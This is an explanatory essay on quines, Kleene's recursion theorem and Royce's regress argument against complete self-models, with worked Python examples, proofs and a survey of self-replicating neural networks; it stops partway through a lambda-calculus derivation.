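# Quines, Kleene's recursion theorem and the regress argument against complete self-models

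## The map of England drawn inside England

A self-model is a representation that a system holds of itself, such as a robot's plan of its own body or a program's copy of its own code. Philosophers have long used the regress argument to claim that no finite system can hold a *complete* model of itself. The model would be part of the system, so it would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include a further model, and so on without end.

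Two constructions from computer science look like counterexamples. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene published a more general result, the recursion theorem. It implies that whatever a program can do with a piece of text, some program can do with its own text. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare introduces the theorem as a way for programs to access their own code even when the programming language has no built-in command for it.

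Quines exist and Kleene's theorem has a proof, so anyone who still defends the regress argument has to say what kind of self-modeling it is about. The answer has to distinguish three abilities. A system may describe itself, meaning it has a copy of its own makeup to work with; simulate itself, meaning it runs a model of its own operation step by step; or predict itself, meaning it correctly states what it will do before it does it. The argument is older than computers, and its best-known version concerns a map.

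### Royce's map

Josiah Royce (1855–1916) taught philosophy at Harvard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* describes him as the leading American defender of absolute idealism, the view that all of reality is ultimately one thing in the thought of a single all-embracing mind. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), a long essay appended to his Gifford Lectures, Royce asked readers to suppose that someone levels a patch of English ground and lays out a map of England on it.

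The regress arises because Royce's map has to be exact. Every contour and marking on the surface of England, natural or man-made, must have its own counterpart on the map. Since the map is itself a marking on that surface, it must contain a small picture of itself with everything on it, and that picture must contain a smaller one. An observer with perfect eyesight who found a last map, with no map inside it, would know that Royce's map was not exact.

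The regress arises because the map lies inside England. The same map laid out in France would need exactly as many parts as England has. Royce allowed that a perfect map was conceivable even if matter consisted of indivisible particles, with one particle of map for each particle of land. But for a map inside England, he had to assume that the ground could be divided forever.

Royce devised the map for a dispute with the British idealist F. H. Bradley, as Peters (2008) explains in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*. Bradley took endless structure of this sort as a sign of contradiction, and so counted space and time as mere appearance. Royce agreed that nobody could ever *finish* drawing the map, but asked us to suppose instead that a perfect map of England already exists inside England, however it got there. Anyone who believes this must believe in infinitely many maps, all present at once,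 with no last one. Bradley would have rejected the claim as absurd, but Royce thought it described an infinite and very orderly thing, since a single short instruction ("map England exactly, inside England") determines the whole series.

### Matching a whole with its part

To show that such a thing need not be contradictory, Royce used a definition that the German mathematician Richard Dedekind had published in 1888. Two collections match one to one if each member of either has exactly one partner in the other. Dedekind called a collection infinite if it matches one to one with some proper part of itself, meaning a part that leaves something out, and finite otherwise.

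The whole numbers are the standard example of a collection that can be matched one-to-one with a part of itself. If 1 is paired with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on, every number gets its own even number, although the even numbers leave out half of the collection. The same doubling matches the even numbers with the multiples of 4, and the multiples of 4 with the multiples of 8. In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919), Bertrand Russell called such collections "reflexive" and gave Royce's England as a striking example. In his retelling, the even numbers are a map of all the numbers, and the multiples of 4 are a map of the map.

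A country with finitely many spots cannot have an exact inner map. Suppose England has one, and take a spot in York, well away from the ground on which the map lies. That spot has an image on the map. The image is also a spot in England, so it has an image of its own, and so on. The spot in York appears only once in this list, because it is not on the map and every later spot is. If some later spot appeared twice, the spot just before it would also have appeared twice, since different places have different images. Going back one step at a time, we would find that the spot in York appeared twice, which is impossible. The list therefore never repeats or ends, so England must have infinitely many spots.

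The proof shows that any collection that matches a proper part of itself is infinite, which is all the regress argument needs. The converse, that every infinite collection matches some proper part of itself, is harder to prove. Russell warned in 1919 that the existing proofs, including an earlier one of his own, were fallacious. Mathematicians now treat the equivalence as a theorem, as in the lecture notes *More on Infinity*, which also state that Dedekind had used self-matching as his definition of infinity.

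Defining the infinite does not show that anything infinite exists, so Dedekind also offered a proof, using the collection of everything he could think about. For any such thing *s*, he could also think about the thought that *s* can be an object of his thinking. Different things give different thoughts of this kind, and some things he could think about, such as his own ego, are not thoughts of this kind. The whole collection can therefore be paired one-to-one with a proper part of itself, which makes it infinite by his definition. Royce admired the proof. Russell was less impressed, and held that logic gives no conclusive reason to believe or disbelieve in infinite collections.

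Royce went much further than Dedekind. He concluded that reality as a whole is infinite in Dedekind's sense and is structured like the map of England. He argued for this against Bradley, using Bradley's own premises. For Bradley, to be real is to be part of one all-inclusive experience, which he called the Absolute. Any fact about the Absolute, such as that it unites all differences, is real, so the Absolute experiences it. That the Absolute experiences it is another fact, which the Absolute must also experience, and so on without end. The universe therefore contains a complete image of itself, and by Dedekind's definition it is infinite. Royce thought the same of the Self in its complete form, but not of our actual mental life from one instant to the next.

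Royce's conclusion about the universe depends on the idealist premise that whatever is real is somebody's experience, which few readers today will grant. He also counted the experience of a fact as a separate fact, which makes the series endless. His argument still shows that if a system contains an exact image of itself in a proper part of itself, then the system is infinite. The regress argument is the contrapositive, that a finite system contains no such image.

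The regress arises only if the map is both exact and a proper part of what it maps, and Royce was careful about both conditions. An inexact map lets one mark stand for many things, as the word "prime" can stand for all the prime numbers, so it can lie inside a finite country without any regress. Real maps are of this sort, and they need not show themselves at all. Nor does a regress arise if the image takes up the whole system. For example, the letters a, b, c and d can stand for one another in a circle, so that b represents a, c represents b, d represents c and a represents d. This four-member system represents itself exactly and completely. Royce mentioned it, compared it with the symmetries of crystals, and set it aside because he was after cases in which a part stands for the whole.

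### A country 1,000 kilometres wide

If the ground has a finest detail, the series of maps within maps must end. Suppose a square country is 1,000 km wide, and the map-maker works at a scale of 1:10 with no mark smaller than 1 mm. The map is 100 km wide, the picture of the map on it is 10 km wide, and the next ones are 1 km, 100 m, 10 m, 1 m, 10 cm and 1 cm wide. The ninth map is a single dot 1 mm wide. A tenth would have to be 0.1 mm wide, which is too small to draw, so the ninth is the last and by Royce's rule the map is incomplete.

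The map fails with the first copy, long before the ninth. The country's surface contains 10<sup>18</sup> squares of 1 mm, and the first map covers only 10<sup>16</sup> of them. Each mark on it therefore has to represent a hundred squares of ground, so it is a summary, one of Royce's inexact maps. The nested copies only make this shortage of space easier to see.

A finer pen would let the map-maker draw only a few more maps. To give every square millimetre of the country its own mark, the first map needs marks 0.1 mm wide. Those marks are now details on the ground, so the second map has to show them as well as the original square millimetres, using marks 0.01 mm wide. By the seventh map the marks would be a ten-millionth of a millimetre wide, about the width of an atom.

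If the ground has no finest detail, the copies shrink towards a definite point. Suppose the map is drawn at one-tenth scale, lies the same way round as the country, and has its western edge 300 km from the west coast. The second map then begins 330 km from the coast, the third 333 km and the fourth 333.3 km, and all of them contain the point 333.333… km from the coast. That point's image on the map falls exactly on the point itself, because 300 km plus a tenth of 333.333… km is 333.333… km. The same holds from north to south. Royce noted in passing that the maps cluster about such a limit, and his contemporary Charles Sanders Peirce made much more of this point that maps itself.

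### The argument for finite systems and machines

Nothing in the argument depends on geography. It applies to any system with parts, and people most often meet it today as an argument about minds and computers. In numbered steps it goes like this:

1. A complete model of a system represents every part of the system.
2. The model lies inside the system, so it is itself one of the system's parts.
3. The model must therefore contain a model of itself. That inner model is also a part of the system, so it must contain a model too, and so on without end.
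4. Each of these models is a further part of the system, separate from the ones before it.
5. A finite system has room for only finitely many separate parts.

It follows that no finite system contains a complete model of itself.

The same regress could arise in a machine, such as a repair robot that has 1,000 memory cells and tries to keep a complete inventory of itself, one line per cell. One cell holds the line about the left wheel. What that cell holds is also a fact about the robot, so a second cell has to describe the contents of the first, a third has to describe the contents of the second, and so on. The lines needed for the left wheel alone fill all 1,000 cells, and no cell is left to describe the contents of the last one.

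One can resist the argument at several places. John Case, a computer scientist, answers it with a robot that copies its program onto a board outside itself, which he pictures in *Machine Self-Reference*. The later sections test premise 4. That premise holds for the map of England because a map at 1:10 is a tenth as wide as the thing it shows, so the map of the map must be a smaller patch of ground than the map itself. Stored text has no scale, so whether something else forces a machine's model of its model to be a separate thing, with its own share of the memory, is a question about how programs work.

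### Programs, inputs and configurations

A program's *text* is the finite string of symbols that makes it up. In the programming language Python, for example, `print(2 + 3)` is a complete program text of 12 characters, counting the spaces. Running it prints 5. The text stays fixed while the program runs, and in general it looks nothing like the output.

Many programs also take an *input*, a piece of data that the user or another program supplies at the start. For example, a program for doubling numbers takes 7 and returns 14. A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can be an input too. A spelling checker for programs takes a program's text and looks for typing errors, and a programmer can run it on its own text.

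An *interpreter*, or universal program, puts this to fuller use. It takes two things, the text *p* of some program and an input *x*, and does whatever *p* would do on *x*. If U is the interpreter, then

U(*p*, *x*) = the result of running *p* on *x*.

So if *p* is the text of the doubling program, U(*p*, 7) is 14. One interpreter can run every program in its language, including programs nobody has written yet, because it reads a program's text and carries out the instructions one at a time. It does not contain the programs it runs.

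Some programs never stop on certain inputs. For example, a program can search for the square root of a whole number *x* by trying 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose square is *x*. It answers 3 when given 9, but runs for ever when given 10. Mathematicians call a function *total* if it gives an answer on every input and *partial* if it may give none on some inputs. Doubling is total, and this square root search is partial. An interpreter must also be partial, because it runs for ever on *p* and *x* whenever the program *p* runs for ever on *x*.

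The last notion is the *configuration*, which is everything about a machine at one moment: the program, the contents of the memory, and the position that the run has reached. Take a program of four lines:

1. Set *n* to the input.
2. If *n* is 0, stop.
3. Subtract 1 from *n*.
4. Go back to line 2.

On input 3, the machine passes through 11 configurations before it stops, including "about to carry out line 4, with *n* equal to 2". On input 3,000, it passes through 9,002. Its program is four lines long in both cases.

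A complete model of this machine could be either a copy of its four lines, which is short and never goes out of date, or a record of its configuration, which changes at every step. The record would have to cover everything in memory, including itself if the machine stores it there. Because the premises of the regress argument are stated only in terms of "parts", a person can accept them with either kind of model in mind. The robot with its inventory was trying to record its configuration, whereas a quine has to reproduce only its text.

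## How a program prints its own text

Python's `print` instruction writes out whatever stands between its quotation marks, so `print('hello')` produces the word hello. Someone who wants a program that prints its own text might therefore try to put the whole program between the quotation marks. This fails because the word `print`, two brackets and two quotation marks come to nine characters, which makes the program at least nine characters longer than anything it prints. If a program of this form printed itself, its length L would have to satisfy

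L = L + 9,

and no finite number does.

Wrapping the program in further print instructions does not help. Each line below is a complete program:

```
print('hello')
print("print('hello')")
print("print(\"print('hello')\")")
```

Every program after the top one prints the program above it, and none prints itself. (A backslash tells Python that the quotation mark after it is part of the text, not the end of it.) The programs are 14, 23 and 34 characters long, and their outputs are 5, 14 and 23. As Ben Lynn notes in his tutorial *Quines*, the result is always "off by one", however many print statements one nests. This is the regress argument again, except that the programs grow with each step, whereas Royce's maps shrink.

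In the lecture slides *The Recursion Theorem*, Keller (2005) asks whether a machine that prints another machine's description must be larger than that machine. A program that consists of one `print` and a quoted text is longer than the text it prints. If this were true of all programs, no program could print itself.

### A two-line quine

A program can also store a text under a name and work on it before printing. In Python, `s = 'hello'` stores the word hello under the name `s`, and `print(s)` prints it. A stored text can contain a gap, written `%r`, which the operator `%` fills with the value to the operator's right. For example, `'s = %r' % 'hello'` gives the text `s = 'hello'`. The quotation marks around hello appear because `%r` inserts a value as a programmer would have to type it.

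A percent sign normally marks a gap, so a text with a gap needs `%%` to produce a single ordinary percent sign. Text between single quotation marks cannot continue onto a new line, so `\n` stands for a line break.

To build the quine, start with a program that has a blank where the stored text will go:

```
s = ________
print(s % s)
```

The lower line takes the text `s`, fills the gap in it with `s` itself, and prints the result. That result should be the program we are writing, so `s` should be a copy of the program with a gap in place of the blank: the characters `s = `, then a gap, then a line break, then `print(s % s)`. In Python's notation this is `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'`. Writing it into the blank completes the program:

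```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program has 40 characters, counting spaces and the line break. The stored string has 20, but it takes up 21 characters between the quotation marks because its line break is written as two characters, `\n`.

When the program runs, the upper line stores the 20 characters and prints nothing. The lower line then goes through them from left to right, copying ordinary characters and replacing the two special marks:

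| Part of the stored string | Characters | What it becomes in the output | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | 4 | `s = ` | 4 |
| `%r` | 2 | `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` | 23 |
| line break | 1 | line break | 1 |
| `print(s ` | 8 | `print(s ` | 8 |
| `%%` | 2 | `%` | 1 |
| ` s)` | 3 | ` s)` | 3 |
| Total | 20 | | 40 |

The third column, read from top to bottom, is the program, character for character. Python's `print` adds a line break to the end of its output, so the output matches a saved file exactly if the file also ends with a line break, as most do.

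### Using one string twice

The lower line uses the string `s` on both sides of the percent sign. On the left, `s` is a template that Python follows, copying the ordinary characters and filling the gap. On the right, `s` is the value that Python puts in quotation marks, without acting on anything inside it. This is why `%r` and `%%` appear in the quoted copy on the upper line of the output but not on the lower line.

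The characters outside the quotation are the code part, and the quotation is the data part. The stored string describes only the code part, with a two-character gap where its own copy belongs. The code can fill that gap without any further description, because it can make a quoted copy of the string from the string itself. Each `print` in the failed attempts needed a new quotation to describe the one before, whereas here one quotation is enough for both the code and itself. John von Neumann used the same division of labour in his design for a self-reproducing machine.

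Keller's Java example makes the double use easier to see because it has no gap. Its stored string holds the program's text up to the point where the string begins. The code prints the string, a quotation mark, the string again and another quotation mark. On the slides, Keller builds the program by trial, starting with a dummy string, replacing it with the program's opening text, and running the program. The output lacks only the closing punctuation, so Keller adds, in both the code and the string, an instruction to print that punctuation. The next run reproduces the program exactly. An English version on the slides reads "Print the string below, followed by the string in quotes." If the same sentence appears below it in quotation marks, a person who follows the instruction writes out both lines.

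A harmless edit to the two-line program carries over to its output only if it is made in the stored string. Comments are an easy test, because Python ignores anything after a `#` sign. If we add the comment `# hello` at the end of the lower line and leave the string alone, the program prints the original 40 characters, without the comment. If we instead add the comment inside the string, after `print(s %% s)`, and leave the lower line alone, the output has the comment in both places. That output differs from the program that produced it, but it prints itself when run.

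### How long a quine has to be

The code part of the two-line program has 17 characters: `s = `, the line break, and `print(s % s)`. The data part has 23, which is the same 17 plus 6. Two of the six are quotation marks and two are the gap mark `%r`. The others are the second percent sign in `%%` and the extra keystroke in `\n`. If the code part has C characters, the total length is

L = C + (C + 6) = 2C + 6,

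which gives 40 when C is 17.

This equation has a finite solution because the length of the quotation depends only on C, and C does not include the quotation. In the failed attempt, the quotation had to be as long as the whole program, so L appeared on both sides and the right-hand side was always larger. Here we can write any code we like, which fixes C, and then quote it, which fixes L. For example, if a programmer adds 1,000 ordinary characters of code that play noughts and crosses, and also adds them to the string, the program still prints itself and grows by 2,000 characters. The constant also goes up by one for each further line break or percent sign in the code.

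The factor of two comes from plain quotation, and other ways of storing the string change it. Quotation marks are awkward in quines because a quotation mark inside a quoted text needs a backslash, which must then appear in the output too, and so on. Keller suggests replacing such characters with their numerical codes, such as 34 for a double quotation mark. A quine that stores its whole string as a list of these numbers is simple to read but several times longer. A quine can also store the string in compressed form if its code can decompress it. When the code is long and repetitive, the whole program may then be less than twice the length of its code part.

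Kleene's recursion theorem implies that every general-purpose programming language, not just Python, has quines, and programmers have written them in dozens of languages.

### Quine's sentence

The entry *quine* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, traces the word to the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), "via Douglas Hofstadter". Quine wrote about paradoxes for general readers in a lecture of November 1961, which *Scientific American* published the next year and which became the title essay of Quine's *The Ways of Paradox* (1976). The paradox that bears his name is a single sentence, which Lynn gives in this form:

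"yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

The sentence means that a seven-word phrase becomes a false sentence when we put a quoted copy of the phrase in front of it. Doing this produces the sentence we have just read, so it amounts to "this sentence is false". If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. But it never uses the words "this sentence" or refers to itself directly.

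The phrase occurs once inside quotation marks and once outside, like the text of a quine. Quine insisted on this difference, which logicians call *mentioning* an expression versus *using* it. In his example, which Lynn repeats, "Boston is populous" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Boston' is disyllabic" mentions the name to talk about a word. Without the inner quotation marks, the second sentence would be false, because cities have no syllables.

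The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned Quine's name into a verb in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. To quine a phrase is to write it in quotation marks and then again without them. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) credits him with the term and repeats an example that is true: "is a sentence fragment" is a sentence fragment. Programmers later adopted the word for programs that print their own text.

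### Why reading the source file does not count

An empty file trivially meets the definition of a quine on any system that accepts it as a program, because it prints nothing when run. Lynn recalls that an entry based on this trick won a prize in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose rules now forbid empty programs.

A program could also open its own source file and print the contents. BASIC has a built-in command, `LIST`, that prints the whole program, and some computer viruses copy themselves by reading the part of memory they occupy. Lynn counts the empty program, `LIST` and the viruses' method as cheating. An expression such as 1 + 1 has the same value in every program, but the output of `LIST` depends on the program that contains it. An instruction to print the source file has the same defect, and it also fails if the file is missing when the program runs.

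The regress argument gives another reason for the rule against reading the source file. The file is a separate copy outside the running program, like a map of England laid out in France, and the argument does not rule out complete models outside the system. A two-line quine is a harder case for the argument because it produces its whole text using only what is written in the program and the ordinary rules of the language.

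### Networks that output their own weights

The length problem reappears in neural networks. These networks consist of layers of units that pass numbers forward, and each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Training sets the weights, which play roughly the same role in a network as the text does in a program. So the natural counterpart of a quine is a network that outputs all its own weights.

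No ordinary network can output all its own weights at once. Suppose the last layer has B output units, each connected to A units in the layer before. That layer alone has A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is more than 1. Chang and Lipson mention two image generators with about 12 million and 1 million weights, each of which outputs a picture of only 784 pixels. Schmidgall (2021) makes the same point about individual units in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, where every output that produces a weight requires at least one additional weight. This is the same problem as the equation L = L + 9, usually with a surplus much larger than nine.

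Chang and Lipson avoided the problem by having the network output one weight at a time. They followed HyperNEAT, an earlier method that describes a network by giving each connection a position and a weight. The input specifies a position in the list of weights, and the output is the weight at that position. Their network had 20,100 weights, so it has to run 20,100 times to output the full list.

Chang and Lipson gave the network a weight's position as a list of 20,100 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at that position. If they had used a single number, neighbouring positions would have given similar outputs, while neighbouring weights can be very different. But connecting 20,100 inputs to the 100 units of the first hidden layer takes about two million connections, far more than the network could reproduce. Chang and Lipson gave these connections random values that training never changed, and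 did not count them among the weights to reproduce. The network therefore outputs only its adjustable weights, and anyone who wants to rebuild it also needs the random values.

Chang and Lipson trained the network to reduce the sum of the squared differences between its weights and its outputs. A perfect quine would score 0. The untrained network scored 90.16, and 100 rounds of ordinary training brought this down to 32.10, an average error of 0.040 per weight. They did much better by alternating a round of training with a step they called regeneration, in which they replaced all the weights with the network's outputs. After ten such cycles the score was 0.86 and the average error 0.0065.

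Regeneration without any training quickly drove all the weights to zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every position, so it reproduces itself perfectly but trivially, like the empty program. The network with the score of 0.86 had weights of normal size, but it was only an approximate quine, whereas a Python quine must reproduce every character of its text.

Chang and Lipson also trained a slightly larger network to recognise handwritten digits while reproducing its weights. It classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, against 96.33% for an identical network trained on digits alone. Further training improved its accuracy but made its self-copying steadily worse.

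Small errors can build up when the outputs of one network become the weights of the next. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) reports that neural network quines lost the ability to perform their other tasks after some generations because each copy was imperfect. In 2021, Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev kept copying stable over many generations by training networks so that small errors did not build up.

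Other researchers have had networks output something shorter than their weights. Schmidgall's networks contain the information needed to rebuild the mechanism that produced them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, trained a language model with 1,185,409 weights to output a 1,791-byte text. A surrounding system runs that text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to output the same text. The text therefore serves both as a program to run and as data to copy, as in a quine. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 texts from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and each of the others had an error that made the program useless. The models copy only the text, which gives a way of training the weights but does not list them.

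A network can output an exact copy of its own weights if they are whole numbers and it produces the output piece by piece. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, built an untrained network of 17,598 units, all of whose connections have weight 1 or −1, that works as a very simple computer with a tape. The tape holds 144,996 bytes that encode the network and the starting contents of its memory. A program of 27 instructions reads the tape once and writes out the 160,512 bytes it encodes, then rewinds the tape and copies it unchanged. Norton gave a computer-checked proof that the resulting 305,508 bytes exactly match the network, its starting memory and its tape. The tape is shorter than what it encodes because it abbreviates runs of repeated bytes.

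## Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine does only one thing with its own text, which is to print it. A program can do many other things with a text, such as count its characters, translate it into another language or search it for errors. Kleene's recursion theorem covers all of them at once. As Case writes it in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, for every program *p* there is a program *e* such that, for every input *x*,

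*e* on *x* = *p* on (*e*, *x*).

Here *p* takes two inputs and *e* takes one. The equals sign means that both sides give the same answer or both run forever.

The program *p* performs some task on any given text. Its first input is the text, and its second, *x*, is whatever else the task needs. By the theorem, there is a program *e* that takes only *x* and performs the same task on its own text. If *p* prints its first input and ignores *x*, then *e* prints *e*, which makes it a quine except that it accepts an input. If *p* counts the characters in its first input, *e* outputs its own length. Whoever writes *p* does not need to know anything about *e*.

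### Fixing an input in advance

The proof needs one tool, a way to turn a two-input program into a one-input program by fixing the first input. For example, if a program multiplies its two inputs, adding a line at the top that sets the first input to 7 produces a program that multiplies its single input by 7. This works for any two-input program, and it does not require understanding how the program works.

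Let s(*p*, *a*) be the text that results from fixing the first input of *p* as *a* in this way. Then, for every *x*,

s(*p*, *a*) on *x* = *p* on (*a*, *x*).

Kleene's *s-m-n theorem* states that a total computable function *s* with this property exists. The *m* and *n* come from the general version, which fixes *m* inputs and leaves *n* open.

In Python the function is a single expression. Suppose that a two-input program finds its inputs already stored under the names `y` and `x`, and that a one-input program finds its input under `x`. The text s(*p*, *a*) is then a line that stores *a* under the name `y`, followed by *p*:

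```
'y = %r\n%s' % (a, p)
```

The gap `%r` takes *a* in quotation marks, as in the two-line quine. The new gap, `%s`, takes *p* unchanged, so *p* remains a set of instructions.

The function s only copies text and never runs *p*, so it gives an answer even when *p* would run for ever. It works the same way whatever the text *a* contains, so *a* can be a program, even *p* itself.

The construction works even in a language without quotation marks. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss carries it out in a tiny language called 1#, whose programs and data are both strings of the symbols 1 and #. The program that s produces there moves its input out of the way, writes *a* into memory one symbol at a time, and then runs the instructions of *p*. The instruction `1#` writes a 1 and `1##` writes a #, so quoting a string makes it two to three times as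 long.

### The proof

Take any two-input program *p*. Write a program *q* that takes two inputs, *y* and *x*, makes the text s(*y*, *y*), and then does whatever *p* does on (s(*y*, *y*), *x*). Now let *e* be the text s(*q*, *q*). For every *x*, the following are all equal:

| Expression | Reason it equals the one above |
|---|---|
| *e* on *x* | |
| s(*q*, *q*) on *x* | *e* is the text s(*q*, *q*) |
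| *q* on (*q*, *x*) | s(*q*, *q*) is *q* with its first input fixed as *q* |
| *p* on (s(*q*, *q*), *x*) | this is what *q* does when *y* is *q* |
| *p* on (*e*, *x*) | s(*q*, *q*) is *e* |

The top and bottom lines together are the theorem.

The definition of *e* is not circular, because a programmer can write *q* using only *p* and the instructions for computing s, without referring to *e*. Once *q* is finished, one application of s produces *e*.

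The text *q* appears twice in s(*q*, *q*), once as the instructions to run and once as the quoted value of *y*. The quine's stored string had the same two roles. When *e* runs, it computes s(*q*, *q*) from its stored copy of *q*. This is the same step that produced *e*, so the result is *e*'s own text.

Here is the whole construction in Python, for the task of deciding whether *x* is the same as a given text. The program *q* is

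```
e = 'y = %r\n%s' % (y, y)
print(x == e)
```

The upper line makes s(*y*, *y*) and stores it under the name `e`, and the lower line performs the task. Applying s to *q* and *q* gives the finished program:

```
y = "e = 'y = %r\\n%s' % (y, y)\nprint(x == e)"
e = 'y = %r\n%s' % (y, y)
print(x == e)
```

Python puts the stored string in double quotation marks because the string contains single ones, and it doubles the backslash to show that it is an ordinary character. The program *q* has 39 characters. The finished program has 87, which is twice 39 plus 9.

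A programmer can change the task by editing only the last line and its copy in the stored string. With `print(e)` the program is a quine. With `print(len(e))` it prints 87, the length of its own source in characters.

### Using the text

The three-line program above answers yes (in Python, `True`) if its input is exactly its own 87 characters, and no to every other input. Case uses such a program as the simplest example of the theorem. A program that quoted its whole text and compared *x* with the quotation would fail for the same reason as the first attempts at a quine.

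Case's next example shows that for any computable function H, however fast it grows, some program of size *n* decides a finite set with more than H(*n*) members. To decide a set is to answer correctly, for every whole number, whether the number belongs to it. The task *p* is to measure the first input, apply H to its size, and output yes if *x* is no larger than the result. By Kleene's theorem, some program *e* does this with its own size, so it outputs yes for the H(*n*) + 1 numbers from 0 to H(*n*).

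Suppose H(*n*) is 10<sup>*n*</sup> and we measure size in characters instead of the bits Case uses. The last line of the Python program becomes `print(x <= 10**len(e))`. The program then has 105 characters and prints `True` for 10<sup>105</sup> + 1 numbers. As Case points out, a program like this cannot work by looking numbers up in a list, because the list would not fit inside the program.

Self-reference is convenient here but not necessary. The program `print(x <= 10**99)` has 18 characters and also prints `True` for far more than 10<sup>18</sup> numbers. The theorem gives one method that works for every H, and nobody has to measure the finished program. More generally, Case claims only that programs can compute everything computable without referring to themselves, but that self-reference often makes proofs and programs shorter.

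The result also holds for some functions H that no program can compute. It is enough that a program can produce, for each *n*, an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on H(*n*), even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Some functions of this kind outgrow every computable function. Case's program *e* accepts *x* if the number of smaller inputs it accepts is at most the *x*th guess at H(*n*). Once the guesses have settled, it keeps accepting inputs until it has accepted more than H(*n*) of them, and then rejects all the rest. The set of accepted inputs is finite and has more than H(*n*) members, although *e* never determines the value of H(*n*).

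Suppose the language has an interpreter U, and let *p* on (*y*, *x*) be U(*x*, *y*), which runs the program *x* on the text *y*. The recursion theorem then gives a program *e* that takes any program as input and runs it on *e*'s own text. If the input is a program that counts characters, *e* outputs its own length. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, calls this application "mind-boggling".

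The interpreter also explains the theorem's name. *Recursion* means defining a function in terms of its own values on other inputs. For example, the factorial of *x* is 1 if *x* is 0, and otherwise *x* times the factorial of *x* − 1. Let *p* on (*y*, *x*) give 1 if *x* is 0, and otherwise *x* times U(*y*, *x* − 1). Although *p* does not refer to itself, the program *e* that the theorem supplies multiplies *x* by its own answer for *x* − 1, so it computes factorials. Jones concludes that a language with an interpreter and a computable s allows recursion even if its designers never provided for it.

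### Two programs that check each other

Imamura's *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) uses the theorem to stop a regress in computer security. Two computers need to exchange confidential data, and each must first check what software the other is running. Hardware in each computer issues a signed *hash* of the software running there, and the other computer compares this hash with the one it expects. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a text of any length, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash.

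Each program therefore needs the hash of the other. Suppose a programmer writes the hash of program B into program A. This changes A's text and so its hash, which the programmer must then update in B. That changes B's hash, so A is out of date again, and the corrections never end. This happens only because the references are circular. If A had to check B but B did not have to check A, the programmer could finish B and then copy its hash into A.

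Imamura's solution relies on a version of the theorem for several programs, which the logician Raymond Smullyan proved. For any finite group of tasks, there are programs that perform them, each with access to the texts of all the programs. Imamura's software, PyReflect, packs templates for all the programs into one block of data and puts a copy of the block into each program. When a program needs to check another, it reconstructs the other's exact text from the block and computes the hash, so no program has to store a hash.

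The method requires the hash to be a computable function of the program text. This is easy when the hardware measures the text itself, as it can with a Python script. If the hardware measures compiled software, each computer must rebuild the other's compiled software bit for bit before computing the hash. In Imamura's test with two such programs, rebuilding and hashing the software took about 100 times as long as hashing the text alone. Because the programs share one block of data, changing one also changes the hashes of all the others, although Imamura describes a way to limit this to the programs that depend on the change.

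### A transformation that must leave some program unchanged

Hartley Rogers popularised another form of the theorem in a 1967 textbook. Let *f* be any total computable function that turns program texts into program texts. Then there is a program *e* such that *e* and *f*(*e*) do the same thing on every input.

If a piece of software edits every program it is given, then by Rogers's form of the theorem there is at least one program whose behaviour it doesn't change. For example, an editor that adds 1 to every program's answer doesn't change programs that run forever, since they never produce an answer.

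Rogers's form of the theorem yields a quine. Let *f*(*y*) be the program that prints the text *y*, which in Python is `print` followed by *y* in brackets and quotation marks. Rogers's form gives a program *e* that behaves like *f*(*e*), which prints *e*, so *e* is a quine. The programs *e* and *f*(*e*) do the same thing, but they cannot be the same text, because their length would have to satisfy L = L + 9. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) illustrates the same distinction with numbers. If we number all programs and let *f*(*n*) be *n* + 1, then *f* changes every number, yet some program *e* does the same thing as program *e* + 1.

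In ordinary programming languages, each form of the theorem follows from the other. To get Rogers's form from Kleene's, take a transformation *f* and let *p* be a program that computes U(*f*(*y*), *x*) on input (*y*, *x*). Kleene's form then gives an *e* that computes U(*f*(*e*), *x*) on input *x*, which is what *f*(*e*) computes on *x*. To get Kleene's form from Rogers's, take a program *p* and let *f*(*y*) be s(*p*, *y*). Rogers's form then gives an *e* that does the same as s(*p*, *e*), so *e* computes on *x* what *p* computes on (*e*, *x*).

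Only the derivation of Rogers's form uses an interpreter. Jones stresses that Kleene's own proof uses s but not U, and *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) also notes this. Kleene's theorem can therefore hold for a language too weak to interpret its own programs.

### Two lines in a paper of 1938

Sources differ on the date of the theorem. Case's slides give 1936, but Jones dates the proof to 1938. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) places the theorem and its complete proof in the last two lines of the second section of a short note that Kleene published in 1938.

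The note was about how to write down *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. On the next page, Kleene used the theorem to prove that there is a largest initial stretch of the ordinals with "constructive notations". He did not draw attention to the theorem in the note. Moschovakis discusses eighteen results that depend on it, in most parts of logic and some of classical analysis.

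The proof is so short that readers have wondered how anyone found it. When some of Kleene's students asked him, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the function s. Moschovakis suspects that this answer was facetious and that similar results in the lambda calculus had helped. Terwijn's *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (2024) states that Kleene found the theorem in the lambda calculus and then translated it.

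The lambda calculus is a formal system in which everything is a function, and any function can take any function as its input, including itself. Let F be any function, and let W be the function that takes an input *x*, applies *x* to itself, and applies F to the result. If we apply W to itself, we get

W(W) = F(W(W)).

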